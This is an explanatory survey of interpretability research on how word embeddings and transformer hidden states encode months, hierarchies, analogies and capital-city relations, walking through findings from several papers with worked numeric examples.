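The months form a circle in word embeddings. Karkada and colleagues (2026) derive this circle from a symmetry in co-occurrence counts. How often two months occur together, relative to chance, depends mainly on the interval between them, so January and March should be about as strongly associated as June and August.

Four seasons are enough to show how this leads to a circle. Suppose that the table that the embeddings have to reproduce looks like this, with invented numbers:

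| | winter | spring | summer | autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| winter | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| spring | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| summer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| autumn | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Each row is the row above shifted by one place. Multiplying the table by the pattern (1, 0, −1, 0) gives (2, 0, −2, 0), so the pattern is an eigenvector with strength 2. The shifted pattern (0, 1, 0, −1) must have the same strength, because moving every season along by one leaves the table unchanged. A constant pattern gives all four seasons the same extra coordinate. The last pattern has strength zero.

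The two patterns with a strength of 2 supply the coordinates:

winter = (1, 0), spring = (0, 1), summer = (−1, 0), autumn = (0, −1)

The points for the four seasons lie on a circle, and moving to the next season is a quarter turn. Korchinski and colleagues' yes-or-no attributes produce rectangles and parallelograms, but the same method produces a circle when the co-occurrence counts follow a cycle.

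With twelve months, the patterns are waves that complete one or more full cycles a year. The once-a-year wave again comes as a pair, a sine and a cosine, which together form the month circle. Co-occurrence falls off roughly exponentially as the interval between months grows, so the slowest waves are the strongest. Faster waves add ripples to the circle. In the plane of the twice-a-year wave, "next month" is a rotation by 60 degrees, so using more dimensions doesn't turn "next month" into a fixed offset.

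The argument also applies to quantities that don't repeat. Historical years form an open curve, and American states form something like a curved map. In vectors trained on Wikipedia, the curve of years has kinks at the two world wars, presumably because so many articles discuss the wars that those years don't follow the same pattern as the others.

Karkada and colleagues set the entry for every pair of months to the level that chance predicts, then built vectors with 1,000 numbers from the rest of the Wikipedia table. The months still formed a circle in the right order, leaving aside *May*, which has another meaning. Other words also depend on the season: *ski* occurs more often near *December* than near *August*, and *beach* does the opposite. Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to recover the circle, but number words from *one* to *seventeen* were not. This resembles the earlier result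 that analogies still worked after pairs like *king* and *queen* were deleted.

The proof applies only to word embeddings, but the hidden states of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, contain a similar circle.

### Circles inside transformers

Engels, Michaud and colleagues had already found such circles in transformers (*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, 2024). They used sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rebuild a hidden state as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. By grouping dictionary vectors with similar directions, they found circles for days of the week and months in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, and for years of the twentieth century in GPT-2.

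They then gave three models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is", covering every starting day or month and every interval up to a full cycle.

| Model | Days correct | Months correct |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 of 49 | 143 of 144 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 of 49 | 125 of 144 |
| GPT-2 | 8 of 49 | 10 of 144 |

GPT-2 has the circles but did no better than guessing, so a model can have the right geometry without being able to use it for this task.

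To test whether Llama and Mistral use the circles, Engels and colleagues changed the hidden state at the word for the day or month. They moved its point on the circle to that of another day or month and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average over all the prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole hidden state, especially for days. The effect faded at around layers 15 to 17, where the model copies the day or month to the last token. When they tried points all over the plane in Mistral, the answer depended on the point's angle.

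The intervention shows that the position on the circle can determine which month the model starts from, but not that the model finds the answer by rotating the circle. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B uses ordinary addition instead. For "six months after August", it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February.

They located the addition in the feed-forward network of layer 18, at the last token. When they swapped the starting month between two prompts just before this network, the answer changed as predicted more than 95% of the time. Just after the network, the success rate of this swap fell by about 80 percentage points, while swapping the answer itself worked nearly every time. They could not reliably detect a circle for the answer at the last token until layers 22 to 25, after the model had combined the two inputs.

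Feucht and colleagues then took the relevant part of the hidden state from the prompt "6+8=" and inserted it into questions about months. As predicted, the model often answered February, about as often as it normally gets month questions right. They also copied the state from a month question into an addition prompt. The model produced the expected sum, or a number exactly 100 too high, in over 60% of cases, and never produced a month. Sums of 3 and 15, which both correspond to March, gave different numbers, so the model had not yet reduced the sum to a month.

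The model does represent the sums on circles, but these repeat every 2, 5 or 10 steps, which suits decimal numbers, rather than every 12. A group of 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in the feed-forward network, performs the addition for months, days, hours and ordinary numbers.

### Seven points or a ring

It is also unclear whether the positions between two days on the circle mean anything. Engels and colleagues found that in Mistral 7B, "very early on Monday" moves the state for *Monday* towards Sunday and "very late" moves it towards Tuesday, which suggested that the circle represents time continuously.

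Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, reproduced the shift in Llama-3.1-8B but found that it was small. Clock times moved a day by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were between 44 and 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size.

They also moved the state along the ring, up to halfway to the next day, in prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". This changed the predicted time by about a minute at most. Moving the state the same distance from "early" to "late", outside the plane of the ring, changed it by one to two hours. Time of day therefore has a separate direction, almost at right angles to the plane of the days, and adding a vector along it shifts the predicted time.

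Addition also works for days of the week if each pair of days has its own vector. Gupta and colleagues turned Monday into Tuesday by adding the difference between the two days' average states. When they moved the state around the ring of days in small, equal steps at layer 2, the output changed little near each day and rapidly in between. The days behave more like seven separate points than a continuous ring, which may be less surprising than it would be for a continuous quantity such as colour.

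The surrounding text does act roughly like an offset. Gupta and colleagues took web page excerpts that end in the name of a day and replaced that name with each of the other six. Changing the context mostly moved all seven days together. Subtracting this common movement reduced the scatter within each day from 0.65 to 0.23 of the ring's radius.

### Animal, mammal and dog

In BATS, the vectors made from counts scored 10% on animals and their categories (*cat* and *feline*) and 4% on other categories (*plum* and *fruit*). Hierarchies can still have a regular geometry without a common offset for "is a kind of". *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) describes one that Kiho Park and colleagues proposed for language models in 2025, in which a narrower concept's vector is the broader concept's vector plus a new part at right angles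 to it.

With invented coordinates, this could look as follows:

animal = (2, 0, 0), mammal = (2, 1, 0), bird = (2, −1, 0), dog = (2, 1, 1)

The step from *animal* to *mammal* is (0, 1, 0), and the step from *mammal* to *dog* is (0, 0, 1). The step from *animal* to *bird* is (0, -1, 0), the reverse of the step from *animal* to *mammal*. Each step is at right angles to the concept it starts from, but the steps have different directions.

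Park and colleagues derived the right angles from how the vectors should affect the model's output. Moving from *bird* to *fish*, for instance, should change which animal the model is likely to mention, but not whether it mentions an animal. In the example, moving from *bird* to *mammal* likewise leaves the first coordinate at 2.

Nava and Wyart offer a simpler explanation, based on co-occurrence counts. Using WordNet, a database that arranges nouns in a hierarchy, they found that words closer together in the hierarchy tend to co-occur more often, and that the association falls roughly exponentially with distance. From this they derive the geometry of a balanced tree, such as one where organisms divide into plants and animals, plants into flowers and trees, and animals into birds and fish.

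The strongest pattern has the same sign for every word. The next has opposite signs for plants and animals, and the two after that separate birds from fish and flowers from trees. The split between plants and animals is stronger than the two finer splits because it involves more words. With the decay rate that Nava and Wyart fitted, its strength is about 2.7, and the finer splits have strengths of about 1.8 each.

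They compared this prediction with word embeddings and with the output matrix of Gemma 2B, using 15-word trees sampled from WordNet. In both cases, the strongest patterns matched the theory much better than they did after the words were randomly shuffled. However, shuffled words are a weak baseline, and each word in the trees had only one meaning within the sample.

Nava and Wyart also repeated Park and colleagues' test for right angles. In Gemma, the step from a broader concept to a narrower one was nearly perpendicular to the broader concept's vector. The same was true of artificial vectors that they calculated from the fitted decay alone, without a language model. Word counts are therefore enough to produce these angles, so the angles don't show that a model has a special mechanism for hierarchies. The angles were not exactly 90 degrees even in the artificial vectors, which had no noise,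 so the count-based theory predicts Park and colleagues' geometry only approximately.

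## Do the hidden states of transformers form the same parallelograms?

A word embedding only has to represent a word, but a transformer's hidden state also contains information about spelling, the surrounding text and what may come next. Any of this can obscure the offset between two meanings. In *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025) tested the parallelogram rule on Llama-2-7b, an open model from Meta. The rule found the right capital city 47% of the time with raw hidden states, and 80% of the time after the researchers multiplied those states by a matrix built from attention heads that copy word meanings.

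### Why next-word prediction could align offsets

The theory is simplest at the end of the network, where the output matrix contains one vector for each token. A token's logit is the dot product of its output vector and the final hidden state **h**, and its probability is proportional to the exponential of the logit. Therefore

log [ P(queen | context) / P(king | context) ] = **h** · (**queen** − **king**)

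where **queen** and **king** are output vectors. Suppose that every context favours *queen* over *king* exactly as much as it favours *woman* over *man*. The ratio argument for word2vec then applies again, with whole contexts in place of neighbouring words, and the four output vectors form a parallelogram.

*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) gives a condition for parallel offsets in a simplified language where every token is a combination of yes-or-no concepts. A context settles some concepts and leaves others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" settles royalty but not gender. If the odds of male to female are the same in every context that leaves gender open, all the gender offsets are parallel, at least within the space spanned by the hidden states for those contexts. Independent concepts meet this condition.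 Real text probably doesn't, because "The ruler of a kingdom is a" should favour *king* over *queen* more strongly than "I am a" favours *man* over *woman*.

Contexts that do settle gender push the offsets into line in another way. In the simplified language, *king* has zero probability in a female context, so the odds of *queen* to *king* are infinite. Training can approach this value but never reach it. Let **v** be the offset from a male word to its female counterpart, **f** the hidden state for a female context and **m** the hidden state for a male one. Training then tries to reduce

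exp(−**f** · **v**) + exp(**m** · **v**)

Each step of gradient descent adds a positive multiple of **f** to **v** and subtracts a positive multiple of **m**. Since **f** and **m** are the same for *king* and *queen* as for *man* and *woman*, both offsets grow in the same direction, and their different starting points matter less and less. Jiang and colleagues prove that the cosine between the two offsets approaches 1.

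The proof keeps the hidden states fixed and considers only these two contexts. The offsets grow only logarithmically with training time, so they may still not be close to parallel when training stops. In simulations, however, concepts became linear even when Jiang and colleagues chose the dependencies between them at random.

Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, connect next-word prediction to a table with a row for each word and a column for each context, much as Levy and Goldberg did for skip-gram. Each entry records only whether the word ever follows the context, not how often. They then subtract each column's average. In a small artificial language about organisms, the strongest pattern in this table separates plants from animals, and the next separates mammals from other animals. The theory requires at least as many dimensions as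 words, but large language models have fewer.

Wibisono and Wang (2023), in *Bidirectional Attention as a Mixture of Continuous Word Experts*, studied models that fill in a missing word using the text on both sides. With one layer and one attention head, such a model is equivalent to a form of word2vec in which the weight of each neighbouring word depends on the rest of the sentence. They extended Allen and Hospedales' paraphrase argument to this case and found that analogies can require much stronger assumptions than in ordinary word2vec. Parallelograms in a transformer are therefore plausible but not guaranteed, and none of these theories covers the hidden states in the middle layers.

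### Counterfactual pairs and the choice of angles

The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that language models represent high-level concepts as directions. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) made it precise with counterfactual pairs, which are two words that differ in only one concept, as *king* and *queen* differ in gender. A concept has a linear representation in the output vectors if the offsets of all its counterfactual pairs are positive multiples of a single direction.

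This is a weaker condition than the parallelogram rule, because the offsets can have different lengths. If the offset from *king* to *queen* were twice as long as the one from *man* to *woman*, gender would still be linear, but king − man + woman would fall short of *queen*.

Other versions of the hypothesis concern hidden states. In one, a linear probe (a weighted sum of a hidden state's entries) can measure the concept. In another, adding a vector to the hidden state changes the concept in the output without changing unrelated concepts. According to *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Park and colleagues' main result is that a suitable inner product unifies the different versions.

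An inner product is a rule for calculating angles and lengths, and the ordinary dot product is one example. A model's predictions don't determine which rule to use. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) gives the general change of coordinates that leaves every prediction the same. For example, suppose that in two dimensions the offset from English to French words is (1, 0) and the offset from male to female words is (1, 1), which is 45 degrees away. If we replace every output vector (x, y) with (x − y, y) and every hidden state (p, q) with (p, p + q), all the dot products between hidden states and output vectors stay the same, so the model makes the same predictions. But the offsets become (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are at right angles.

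Park and colleagues choose the coordinates according to meaning. Two concepts are causally separable if changing one doesn't affect the other. Language and gender are separable, for instance, because *king*, *queen*, *roi* and *reine* cover all four combinations. A causal inner product is one that puts separable concepts at right angles. Park, Choe and Veitch estimate it as

⟨**x**, **y**⟩ = **x**ᵀ C⁻¹ **y**

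where C is the covariance matrix of the output vectors, which records how much they vary in each direction. Multiplying by its inverse has the same effect as rescaling the space so that the vocabulary is equally spread out in all directions. Arora and colleagues assumed that word vectors had this property, whereas here it follows from the choice of coordinates.

The same matrix converts an offset between output vectors into a vector to add to a hidden state. For the gender offset **g**, this vector is C⁻¹**g**. Adding it changes the log odds of *queen* to *king* by **g**ᵀC⁻¹**g**, which is always positive. It changes the log odds of French to English by **l**ᵀC⁻¹**g**, where **l** is the language offset, and this is zero if the two offsets are at right angles under the new rule. Adding C⁻¹**g** to the final state after "Long live the" should therefore make *queen* more likely relative to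 *king* without switching the text to French.

Park and colleagues tested the definition on LLaMA-2 by estimating a direction for each concept from pairs in a word analogy dataset. The offsets of these pairs were more parallel to the concept's direction than those of random pairs. This supports the hypothesis, but random pairs are an easy baseline to beat, since even mismatched countries and capitals would share a direction.

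The right angles are also weak evidence. The forum post *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that the orthogonality in this work appears almost everywhere, including where it should not. Some of it is expected because unrelated directions are nearly perpendicular in any space with thousands of dimensions.

The definition also leaves out many concepts. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) points out that the definition requires pairs of single tokens, which don't exist for a concept such as truthfulness, and that one pair can fit several concepts. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) treats the hypothesis as a family of claims that differ in which representations count as the same. This matters because a change of coordinates like the one above keeps parallel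 offsets parallel but can change angles and nearest neighbours.

### Heads that copy meanings and heads that copy tokens

Feucht, Wallace and Bau chose their coordinates based on what certain attention heads copy. In text that repeats itself, an induction head finds the earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what came next. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) identified two types, token induction heads, which copy the next token exactly, and concept induction heads, which copy the meaning of a whole word, even one made of several tokens.

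To find the concept heads, Feucht, Todd and colleagues built prompts from random tokens followed by a word or name, and then repeated the random tokens. If the word is *waxwing*, which the tokenizer splits into *w*, *ax* and *wing*, the model should predict *w* at the end of the repeated tokens. They saved each head's output at that position, inserted it into a prompt whose first half contained unrelated tokens, and measured how much the probability of *ax* increased one position later. A head that carries only the next token should affect *w* but not *ax*, so a head that raises the probability of *ax* is probably carrying the whole word.

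A head's concept-copying score is its average effect over 1,024 such words and names. The token-copying score uses random tokens instead and measures the effect on the first one. In Llama-2-7b and three other open models, the top-scoring heads on the two measures overlapped little. Concept heads were mostly in the early to middle layers, while token heads were more scattered and more often in late layers.

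The two kinds of head also attend to different tokens. When Llama-2-7b was about to copy *windowpane*, token heads attended to the word's first token and concept heads attended to its last, where earlier studies had found that models tend to store a word's meaning.

Feucht, Todd and colleagues then disabled the heads by replacing their outputs with averages. Without the concept heads, Llama-2-7b got worse at translating words and giving synonyms and antonyms, but it could still copy nonsense. With the token heads disabled instead, it could still translate but failed to copy nonsense. When 32 token heads were disabled, it paraphrased a sentence it was supposed to copy, changing "in many cases have caught myself" to "I have caught myself many times". However, some heads do both jobs, the separation was weaker for single-token words, and the results for disabling token heads were less clear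 in Pythia-6.9b.

### Capitals through the concept lens

A hidden state in Llama-2-7b has 4,096 numbers. Each attention head uses a value matrix V to compress a state to 128 numbers, and then a matrix O, separate from the one that produces logits, to expand the result to 4,096 again. The product OV therefore gives what the head would add to the residual stream if it attended only to that token. The concept lens is the sum of these products over the 80 heads with the highest concept-copying scores:

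L = Σ O V

The token lens is the same sum over the top 80 token heads. These heads are in different layers, so the model never applies this sum to a single state. Feucht, Wallace and Bau use heads from several layers because this had worked in earlier research on function vectors, which represent a task instead of a word.

Invented coordinates show how such a lens could help. Let the first number separate capitals from countries, the second identify the country, and the third represent spelling:

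Athens = (1, 0, 3), Greece = (0, 0, −2), China = (0, 2, 1), Beijing = (1, 2, −3)

Athens − Greece + China is (1, 2, 6). This is 9 units from *Beijing* but only 3.6 from *Athens*, so the search returns *Athens*. A lens that removes the third number turns both the sum and *Beijing* into (1, 2).

Feucht, Wallace and Bau put the same prefix before every word in a task. For capitals, they ran "She travelled to Athens", "She travelled to Greece" and so on, each in a separate prompt, and saved the hidden state of the last token at a chosen layer. They multiplied each state by L, calculated Athens − Greece + China, and checked whether *Beijing* was the nearest word. They repeated this for every combination of two word pairs in the task.

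The 80% accuracy with the concept lens matched the model's own accuracy when it completed the same task from five examples in the prompt. The score isn't comparable to those in word2vec tests because the candidates were only the words in the task, not the full vocabulary. The common-capitals category has 23 pairs, which gives 46 candidates, so a random guess is right about 2% of the time. Another Chinese city, such as *Shanghai*, can't be chosen over *Beijing* because it isn't a candidate.

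In another respect the test was harder, because the search evidently didn't exclude the words used in the sum, which were often the wrong answers it returned. Without that exclusion, the search can succeed only if the two offsets are fairly similar. The result is therefore evidence of shared offsets in the transformed states, although the paper doesn't report the angles between them.

Which lens worked better depended on the task. The concept lens did best on capitals and on family words such as *uncle* and *aunt*. The token lens did best on many grammatical changes that affect spelling, such as *code* to *coding*. Plural nouns worked with both, perhaps because a plural differs from its singular in meaning as well as in its final *s*. Verb forms such as *search* and *searches* worked only with the token lens. For adverbs, comparatives and superlatives, neither lens did better than the sum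 of all the model's attention heads.

Accuracy on currencies was much lower without the prefix "You will have to pay in", possibly because a word like *real* isn't recognizable as a currency on its own. For common capitals and nationalities, accuracy was slightly higher without a prefix.

Summing 80 matrices of rank 128 can produce a matrix of full rank, and both lenses had full rank, so strictly speaking neither restricts the states to a smaller space. To find out how many dimensions the arithmetic needs, Feucht, Wallace and Bau ranked the directions of each lens by how strongly it transmits them and removed the weaker ones. At each task's best layer, keeping 256 of the 4,096 directions was enough to maintain accuracy.

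Vector arithmetic failed on many other tasks. It was bound to fail on some, such as opposites, which are symmetric, and the first letter of a word, which many words share. Other tasks, such as matching national parks to states, may be too complex for the model to represent directly in a word's hidden state. The arithmetic also did worse on present participles than on capitals, even though participles seem simpler.

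The study covers one model, Llama-2-7b from 2023, and its baselines were the raw states and the sum of all heads. A comparison with eighty randomly chosen heads would have shown how much the results depend on choosing the concept heads. The study also doesn't test whether the model uses these offsets when it names a capital.

### Can a regression find the arithmetic?

In *Functional Subspace, Where Language Models Can Use Vector Algebra to Solve Problems*, Lee and Vijayan (2026) looked for vector arithmetic in models as they solved tasks. They gave six open models (6 to 32 billion parameters) prompts with five worked examples and a final question. The tasks were to give antonyms, synonyms, capitals, French translations, the companies behind products, and athletes' sports.

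They used principal component analysis to find the 30 directions in which the hidden states varied most, which accounted for 40–90% of the variance. For each direction and layer, they then fitted the equation

a = αq + βs + γ

to 1,000 worked examples. Here q, s and a are the coordinates of the question word, the separator and the answer along that direction, and α, β and γ are fitted constants. R² is the share of the variation in a that the equation explains.

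The average of the three highest R² values was between 0.80 and 0.99 for every model and task except French translation in Gemma 3 27B, where it was 0.65. When Lee and Vijayan shuffled the answers, this average was never above 0.02. Real answers are much more predictable than shuffled ones, but this isn't evidence that the model uses the equation to calculate them.

One reason is that the reported values are the best of many. GPT-J has 28 layers, so its score for a task comes from the best three of 840 regressions. Shuffling the answers shows that chance can't produce such high values, but not what the chosen directions represent. For example, if one direction encoded a token's position in the prompt, the question, separator and answer in each example would have similar coordinates. R² would then be high even if the direction contained nothing about capitals, and shuffling the answers would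 still destroy the match.

R² also doesn't separate the question's contribution from the separator's. R² tends to be higher in the late layers, where the separator's state may already contain the model's prediction because the separator comes just before the answer. If it does, the regression links a finished prediction to the answer without showing how the model made it.

The equation is also more flexible than the parallelogram rule. With α = −1, it swaps the two words in a pair, so it can fit antonyms along one direction, which no fixed offset can do. A good fit along three directions doesn't mean that the full sum would be closer to *Paris* than to *Rome*.

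Lee and Vijayan also tested whether changing these directions affects the answer. In four of the models, they doubled the hidden state's coordinates along the three directions with the highest R², at the last separator in the prompt and in five middle layers. As a control, they made changes of the same size along the three directions with the lowest R². The table shows how often the answer changed in 100 prompts, with the control second.

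| Model | Athlete and sport | Country and capital | Product and company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B | 100%, 10% | 100%, 25% | 100%, 16% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 100%, 9% | 96%, 8% | 100%, 18% |
| GPT-J-6B | 98%, 12% | 99%, 1% | 100%, 8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 70%, 2% | 72%, 0% | 9%, 6% |

The directions with high R² clearly matter in most of these cases. But the test counts any change of answer, including a change to nonsense. If the model used the equation, we should be able to predict the new answer. For example, replacing the part of the state that represents *France* with the part for *Japan* should produce *Tokyo*. The three directions with the highest R² also divide questions, separators and answers into clusters. Changing these directions may just make the separator look less like a separator, which would disrupt almost any way of finding the answer.

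A high R² does not guarantee that a model uses the corresponding directions. In Gemma 3, the R² for products and companies was 0.89, yet changing those directions altered the answer only 9% of the time, hardly more often than in the control.

### Similar patterns with different offsets

Concepts can be arranged similarly in two domains without sharing offsets. In *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure*, Cowley, Lau and colleagues (2026) compared words for states of water with temperatures in Celsius. They represented each concept in Gemma 2 2B by the average hidden state for texts that express it minus the average for texts that don't. They calculated offsets within each domain, such as from icy water to boiling water and from 1 to 100 °C.

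The parallelogram rule did not hold between the water and Celsius domains. At layer 10, the average cosine between matching offsets was only 0.07, an angle of about 86 degrees. Adding the offset from icy to boiling water to the vector for 1 °C would therefore not give the vector for 100 °C. Even within a domain, the offsets from colder to warmer had an average cosine of 0.16 for water and 0.24 for Celsius, so neither domain has a single "warmer" direction. Noise could explain part of this, because many of the temperature vectors had little effect when Cowley and colleagues added them to the model's hidden states.

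The pattern of offsets was nevertheless similar in the two domains. For example, if the offset from icy to boiling water is closer in direction to the one from cold to hot than to the one from cool to warm, then the offset from 1 to 100 °C should be closer to the one from 8 to 55 °C than to the one from 15 to 35 °C. Cowley and colleagues ranked all pairs of offsets in each domain by similarity. The rank correlation between the domains was 0.62, compared with an average of 0.31 when they randomly reassigned the water words to temperatures. This baseline is above zero because two offsets that share an endpoint tend to be similar. Two larger models, OLMo 3.1 32B and Qwen3 32B, gave consistent results.

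Offsets matched better between closely related domains. Cowley and colleagues compared five professions using six roles, so that doctor and patient, for example, correspond to lawyer and client. The average cosine between matching offsets at layer 10 was 0.36, and it reached 0.55 for medicine and dentistry. A cosine of 0.55 is an angle of 57 degrees, just inside the 60-degree limit for a search that doesn't exclude the inputs. In the test of overall arrangement, however, only two of the ten pairs of professions did significantly better than chance. Cowley and colleagues suggest that the professions are too similar for that test to isolate the analogy. They also note that showing that a model uses these relations would require evidence about its internal circuits, which their measurements don't provide.

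## How does a transformer turn a country into its capital?

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, took a vector that GPT-2 Medium had produced while naming the capital of Poland and inserted it into the model as it processed nonsense text about China. The model's top prediction changed from *China* to *Beijing*. The vector was the output of one of the model's own feed-forward networks, not calculated from pairs of words, so the experiment is evidence about how the model finds an answer as well as where words lie in its vector space.

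### From *Poland* to *Warsaw*

The original prompt contained a question about the capital of France, the answer *Paris*, and then a question about the capital of Poland. GPT-2 Medium has 24 layers, numbered 0 to 23. Merullo and colleagues applied the logit lens to the last token's hidden state after each layer. Up to layer 11, the top tokens were nonsense. *Poland* was the top token from layer 15 to layer 18, and *Warsaw* from layer 19 to the end.

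Each layer applies attention first and its feed-forward network second. In layer 19, the top token was still *Poland* after the attention step and became *Warsaw* after the feed-forward network added its output.

Merullo and colleagues describe this as applying a function. The model first brings up the argument, the word the question is about, and then replaces it with the answer. They saw the same order when models capitalized a colour word or put a verb into the past tense ("Today I abolish. Yesterday I"). The pattern appeared in most of the six models they tried, from the smallest GPT-2 to the 176-billion-parameter BLOOM. The switch from argument to answer usually came about two thirds of the way through the layers. The pattern looked clearer in models with more layers, but this may only be because there are more points at which to read the state.

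### Moving the update vector to another prompt

If the network in layer 19 had simply added "Warsaw", its output would be useless for any other country. To test whether it had, Merullo and colleagues used a text that leads the model to predict a country without asking for its capital. They repeated three random words followed by the country, as in "table mug free China table mug free China table mug free", which GPT-2 Medium continues with *China*.

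They then ran the same text again, but replaced the feed-forward output of each of the last six layers (18 to 23) with the update vector from the Poland prompt. They did the same for capitalizing and for the past tense, each time with a vector from a single ordinary prompt.

| Task | Target became the top token | No real effect |
|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 21.3% | about 37% |
| Capitalizing colour words | 53.5% | about 4% |
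| Present to past tense | 7.8% | about 19% |

The mean reciprocal rank of the right capital rose from about 1/10 to about 1/3. This measure scores first place as 1, second as 1/2 and tenth as 1/10, so the rise is equivalent to moving from roughly 10th place to 3rd. That overstates the typical result, because the 21.3% of cases in first place contribute 0.213 of the mean. The other cases average only about 0.15, which corresponds to sixth or seventh place.

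The vectors also worked on other kinds of words. The capital vector came from a question about a country, but it raised the capitals of American states from about 17th to 4th in the model's ranking. It had no effect on about 20% of them. The past-tense vector helped irregular verbs about as much as regular ones, which is hard to explain if it just encodes the ending *-ed*.

When the capital vector failed, the top token usually remained the country, but sometimes it became the wrong city, such as *Vienna* for Armenia. Merullo and colleagues suspect that the model only weakly associated less common countries with their capitals. Tokenization caused other errors. GPT-2 splits *Purple* into *Pur* and *ple*, so the capitalizing vector would have to turn *purple* into *Pur*, a fragment that begins many other words.

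The choice of layers mattered too. Replacing a single feed-forward output in any layer from 18 on raised the target's ranking by about the same amount, but not to the top. Merullo and colleagues found these settings for GPT-2 Medium by manual analysis. In GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, the capitalizing vector again worked very well, but the vectors for capital cities and the past tense had much weaker effects. The researchers could not tell whether GPT-J solves those tasks in a less general way or whether they had chosen the wrong layers.

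### What a fixed vector can and cannot supply

How can a vector from a question about Poland lead to *Beijing*? The insertion covers the last six layers, so the answer is mostly a matter of adding up logits. Let **h** be the last token's final hidden state without any feed-forward outputs from those layers, **o** the update vector, and **w** the output vector of some word. The word's logit is then

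**w** · (**h** + 6**o**) = **w** · **h** + 6 **w** · **o**

This ignores the rescaling of the state before the output matrix and any change in what attention copies after the insertion. With those simplifications, the second term doesn't depend on **h**, so the vector adds the same amount to *Beijing*'s score whether the text is about China or Poland.

Suppose that the six copies add 4 to the logit of every capital and subtract 3 from that of every country. With invented starting values for the nonsense text about China, the result is:

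| Token | Before | Added | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 10 | −3 | 7 |
| Beijing | 5 | +4 | 9 |
| Poland | 3 | −3 | 0 |
| Warsaw | 2 | +4 | 6 |

*Beijing* scores higher than *Warsaw* only because its score was already 3 higher before the update. The update vector supplies "name a capital", and the rest of the state determines which one. Averaged offsets between word embeddings had the same limitation.

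The errors also fit this account. If *Armenia* starts at 10, *Yerevan* at 2 and every other capital lower, *Armenia* ends at 7 and still ranks first. If *Vienna* starts at 4 instead, it ends at 8 and ranks first.

The transfer test shows that the vector from the Poland prompt works for some other countries, but the feed-forward network might still produce a quite different vector when the question is about China.

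### Recall and copying

Merullo and colleagues also removed feed-forward networks, starting from the last layer and working down. They compared prompts that require the model to recall the answer with prompts that contain it. For capitals, the prompt containing the answer first stated that the capital of Poland is Warsaw. With that prompt, *Warsaw* ranked first from layer 16 on in GPT-2 Medium, and *Poland* never ranked first.

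The colour prompts differed by only one letter. Each gave a worked example, then listed coloured objects and asked for the colour of one. If the example answer was "Silver", the model had to turn *brown* in the list into *Brown*. If it was "silver", the model could copy *brown* unchanged.

Removing 24 of BLOOM's feed-forward networks, which together hold 39 billion parameters, lowered accuracy by 17% when the model could copy the colour and by 73%, to 1%, when it had to capitalize the word. The other models showed the same contrast. Late feed-forward networks therefore matter much more for recall than for copying, which attention heads can do without them. But the removals don't show what those networks add, which might not be a fixed vector.

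A variation on this experiment is better evidence for a fixed vector. GPT-2 Medium completed 41% of the capitalizing prompts correctly when intact, and 4.5% after the top third of its feed-forward networks were removed. Replacing those networks with the capitalizing vector raised accuracy to 29.5%, so one constant vector recovered most of the lost accuracy. Subtracting the vector instead gave 0%, and in other texts subtraction turned capitalized words back into lower case, as it should if the vector is an offset.

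The closest equivalent test for capitals used a prompt without a worked example. Given only "What is the capital of Poland?", GPT-2 Medium starts a full sentence with "The". Inserting the capital vector in layers 19 to 23 raised the share of immediate correct answers from 5.6% to 33.0%. Much of this gain probably comes from the switch from full sentences to direct answers, since the model may be able to name the capital even when it begins with "The".

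### Relations without the pattern

The mappings from country to capital, from word to capitalized word and from verb to past tense are all roughly one-to-one. Merullo and colleagues therefore tested six more relations in GPT-2 Medium for the same switch from argument to answer.

| Relation | Type | Accuracy | Argument, then answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person to nationality | many-to-one | 73.2% | no |
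| Country to language | many-to-many | 71.2% | no |
| Animal to category | many-to-many | 30.4% | no |
| Noun to plural | one-to-one | 51.6% | only sometimes |
| Verb to third person | one-to-one | 22.4% | yes |
| Adjective to *un-* form | one-to-one | 12.0% | yes |

The model did best on nationalities and languages, two relations for which it did not show the pattern, so it must have some other way to retrieve them. Merullo and colleagues compare this result to word embeddings, where one offset cannot map several words exactly to the same answer.

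The evidence for this limit is weaker than the evidence for the update vectors, because it comes only from the logit lens. The test shows that *Argentina* doesn't rise to the top before *Spanish*, but not that a vector from one language question would fail in another. By the logit argument above, such a vector could work if it raised all languages equally and the state for Argentina already favoured *Spanish* over *French*. Plurals also don't fit a clean rule, because they are one-to-one but mostly didn't show the pattern.

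### Enriching the subject and extracting the answer

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) gave a different account of how models recall facts. They studied about 1,200 statements each for GPT-2 XL and GPT-J that the models completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by". In their account, the hidden state of the subject (*Beats Music*) already contains the answer, along with much else, and attention heads extract it.

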